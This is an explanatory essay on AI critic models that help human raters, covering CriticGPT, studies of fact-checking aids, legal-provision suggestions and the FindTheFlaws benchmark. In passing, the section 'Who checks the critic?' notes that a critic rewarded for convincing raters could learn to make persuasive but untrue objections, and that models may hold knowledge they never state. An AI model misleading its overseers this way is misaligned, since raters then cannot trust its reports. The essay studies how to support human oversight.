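AI critics help people find more flaws, at least in summaries and computer code, but they also point out flaws that don't exist. In the most thorough study of fact-checking aids, raters became more accurate when the AI gave them evidence without a verdict. When it also gave its verdict and reasoning, they accepted its mistakes. Once the raters had more practice, even evidence without a verdict made no clear difference.

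### How a critic works

A critic model reads a question and an answer, including any reasons, and writes comments on what seems wrong. The rater decides whether to believe the comments and then judges the answer. If the reply about the swollen calf mentions recent surgery, for example, the critic might quote that sentence and comment that the user never mentioned surgery. The rater can check this by rereading the user's message.

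In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise short summaries of one aspect of a text. One summary gave a medieval kingdom as the setting of a story about a quiet king. The critique was that the story is set in a video game, which is clear from its last words, "Minecraft Steve".

People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't, and most of the extra flaws came straight from the critiques. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but were generally also better at criticising their own.

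A longer list of flaws doesn't necessarily lead to a better verdict, since almost any summary leaves something out. The critic also produced a criticism whenever the researchers asked for one, even if the answer was perfect. Stronger evidence comes from summaries that people had written to mislead, because the researchers knew the intended flaw in each. People with the critic's help found that flaw about 50% more often than people without it.

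### Flaws found and flaws invented

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to comment on code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They were supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT on these rankings, much as in ordinary RLHF.

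CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per piece of code. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found errors in hundreds of ChatGPT training examples that raters had marked as flawless, and most of those examples weren't about code.

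But longer critiques, which tend to catch more bugs, also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. The researchers could adjust this balance. They generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest total of

reward model's score + k × number of passages criticised

A larger k favours longer critiques, which find more real problems and invent more false ones.

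Some reviewers started with CriticGPT's comments and edited them, often deleting comments and less often adding them. Their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. These reviewers caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did, so they seem to have helped mainly by removing invented bugs.

How much harm the false objections do depends on how well the rater can spot them. Suppose that 80 of 100 replies are right. A critic finds the real flaw in 16 of the 20 wrong replies, but invents a flaw in 24 of the right ones. The rater approves every reply that gets no objection, and correctly judges a share q of the 40 objections, whether they are real or invented. The number of replies judged correctly is then

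56 + 40q

The critic raises no objection to 56 of the 80 right replies. A rater who believes every objection and approves the other replies judges 72 correctly (those 56 plus the 16 wrong replies that the critic objected to), while a rater who approves everything judges 80 correctly. The rater does better with the critic than by approving everything only if they are right about more than 60% of the objections. If they are right about 80% of them, they judge 88 replies correctly.

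### Evidence or a verdict?

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI's work raters should see. Their AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained whether the quotations supported each claim, and gave a verdict. A program checked that the quotations matched the search results word for word.

The researchers showed different parts of this output to nine groups of raters, while a tenth group worked without help. Each group had about 72 people. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the checker was least confident. The checker got only 60.5% of these right, so raters had good reason not to follow it blindly.

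| What raters saw | Accuracy where the checker was right | Accuracy where the checker was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. Only search results with quotations significantly improved overall accuracy. They improved accuracy when the checker was right and didn't reduce it when the checker was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts improved accuracy more when the checker was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than people with no help when it was wrong.

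Telling raters how confident the checker was didn't solve this. Its confidence was low on all these sentences, but people who saw it along with the checker's reasoning and verdicts still followed too many of its mistakes. Showing search results without the selected quotations made little difference. Showing one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't also made little difference, though this gave people twice as much to read as any other form of help.

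One likely explanation is that the quotations could help raters even when the checker drew the wrong conclusion from them. If a checker finds the right web page but misreads it, a rater who sees the quotation without the verdict may still read it correctly. The notes that Zhu and colleagues added beside false claims instead give the reader a verdict to accept.

Paying for accuracy reduced over-reliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, but not here. Raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right, yet those who saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unaided raters when the checker was wrong.

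The benefit of the quotations also disappeared in a later round, when raters from the same pool had had more practice at checking facts. Raters without help now got 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences right. Quotations did not significantly improve on this, and the checker's full output, including its confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Perhaps the raters had become better at finding evidence themselves. A developer who tests an aid on new raters would therefore need to test it again a few months later.

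### Sending the hard cases to people

Jain and colleagues propose a system in which people judge the sentences where the checker has low confidence, and the checker judges the rest. They ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results, and took the majority verdict of the remainder. The checker's confidence was the share of those remaining results that matched the majority. For example, if 20 out of 33 usable results were "accurate", its confidence was 61%, which was below the 62% cut-off, so the sentence went to people.

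The whole system was 91.3% accurate when raters were given search results and quotations and 89.3% accurate when they had no help, while the checker alone was 87.7% accurate. But the raters with help came from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before, so they had probably had more practice. In a later comparison of practised raters, the system was 90.5% accurate with quotations and 90.3% accurate without them. Most of the apparent benefit of the quotations may therefore have come from practice.

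Dividing the work this way is still useful, since the system beat the checker alone in every round. But it requires an AI whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, as this one's was. It also leaves many errors uncorrected. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the checker made about 236 mistakes on the 1,918 sentences, and about 125 of them were on sentences that no person would see because the checker's confidence was above the cut-off. Even if people judged all the other sentences perfectly, the system would reach only about 93.5% accuracy.

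Sending people every sentence wouldn't fix this, because they were less accurate than the checker on the sentences it was confident about. A developer could have experts check a random sample of the confident verdicts, which would at least show what kinds of mistakes the system was missing.

### Arguments for and against each option

Another way to avoid giving raters a verdict is to show them the case for and against several answers. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tried this with people reporting illegal posts on social media. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires people who report a post to explain why it is illegal, and most don't know the law well enough to do this easily.

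The experiment had 450 participants in Germany. Each looked through 12 posts, two of them illegal, and chose which legal provision each illegal post broke. A third had no AI help. Another third saw one provision highlighted, with a short reason for choosing it. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted. In both AI groups, the AI favoured the right provision for one illegal post and a wrong one for the other.

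When the AI favoured the wrong provision, 74% of people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right one, compared with 46% of those who saw a single suggestion. When the AI was right, 82.0% of people who saw both sides chose correctly, compared with 86.7% of those who saw a single suggestion, a difference that could be due to chance. If both differences are real, the single suggestion leads to more correct choices overall only when the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. People who saw both sides also took longer, with a median of about 236 seconds per decision compared with 204.

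The benefit was greatest when the AI suggested a provision close to the right one, such as incitement to crime instead of incitement to hatred. It was smaller when the AI suggested an irrelevant provision, such as forging data, because people more often rejected those suggestions anyway.

People who saw arguments on both sides wrote no better explanations of why a post was illegal than people who saw one suggestion or had no help. When the AI favoured a provision that was too broad, they also chose severe penalties, such as removing the post or suspending the account, at least as often (91.7% against 81.5%, a difference that could be chance). Sekwenz and colleagues count these choices as over-removal, but the posts were illegal, so removing them may often have been right.

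It is also unclear how much the arguments themselves helped. Only one version highlighted an answer, and removing the highlight alone might have prevented many of the mistakes. The researchers compared accuracy only between the two groups with AI help, so the results don't show whether reading the arguments was better than having no help.

### Testing the critics

A critic that only labels an answer wrong gives the rater nothing to check. *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of test questions by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), therefore tests separately whether a model can detect if a worked solution is flawed and whether it can identify the same flaw that human experts found. A language model decides whether the tested model's description of the flaw matches the experts' description.

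GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling whether solutions to hard science questions were flawed, but worse at saying what the flaw was. The table shows how often the best model tested and human experts correctly identified the flaw.

| Material with a known flaw | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Sentences about surgery | 82% | 85% |
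| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons | 40% | 26% |

The medical figure probably understates how well experts do, because it compares one clinician with a standard that several clinicians set. The models also date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The naming score covers only flawed solutions, so it doesn't penalise a critic for inventing flaws in sound ones. A developer who picked a critic by this score alone could end up with one that reports flaws in every solution.

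The last row is the most worrying for using critics to judge reasons. When an argument reaches the wrong verdict, the critic has a clue that it contains a mistake. Without that clue, both models and people missed subtle errors. Some of the low score may come from disagreement about the main fault, since even skilled programmers rarely described it the same way.

### Who checks the critic?

A rater who can't judge an AI's reasons may not be able to judge a critic's reasons either, since those also come from an AI. A second critic could check the first, but the rater would then have to judge the second. Training a critic by rewarding it for convincing raters makes this worse, because it can learn to make convincing objections whether or not they are true.

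McAleese and colleagues partly avoided this problem when training CriticGPT by using bugs that the contractors had planted and could therefore recognise in a critique. They worried that contractors would otherwise struggle to check obscure claims. Contractors did agree less about which critiques were better when the code had no planted bug, and training on those comparisons produced worse critics.

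The usual reply is that a specific objection is easier to judge than a whole argument. Saunders and colleagues call this a key assumption of their approach, and give the example that it is easier to confirm a bug in code than to find one. The difference can be large, as in one of their artificial tasks, where the model gets a logical formula made of many short clauses and has to make each letter true or false so that every clause holds. A rater must check every clause to approve the answer, but only the clause that the critic says has failed to confirm an objection.

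The researchers chose their artificial tasks partly because criticisms of the answers would be easy to check, so these tasks can't show how often that is true elsewhere. There is some evidence from real code, where reviewers working with CriticGPT removed some of its invented bugs. They could run the program to see whether a bug was real. Criticisms should also be easy to check when they concern arithmetic or a document that the rater can read. For example, anyone who reads "5 + 8 + 28 is 41, not 31" can confirm in seconds the mistake that the judge in Wang's study missed.

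However, raters can't always check an objection, even when it is short and specific. A rater who doesn't know Lojban can't tell whether a critic is right that a Lojban sentence uses the wrong particle. Objections about how much the evidence proves are also harder to check. A critic might object that a long flight and swelling in one leg don't make a clot much more likely than a ruptured cyst. To judge that, the rater has to know how common each condition is and how often it causes these symptoms, which is nearly as hard as judging the diagnosis.

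A critic's objection can be true without making the answer wrong. Suppose the reply about the calf says that the patient flew yesterday when the flight was two days ago. The critic is right to point this out, but the diagnosis may still be correct. If it is, a rater who rejects the reply because of the date has misjudged the answer.

The reply also doesn't help when the critic raises no objection, because the rater has nothing specific to check. The critic may have raised none because the answer has no flaw, because it missed the flaw, or because it couldn't explain it. Saunders and colleagues compared models' ability to detect flawed answers with their ability to explain the flaws. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two was shrinking in larger models, which suggests that models may have relevant knowledge that never appears in their critiques. In the invented example with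 100 replies, the critic missed 4 of the 20 wrong ones. Even a rater who was good at judging objections would approve all four.
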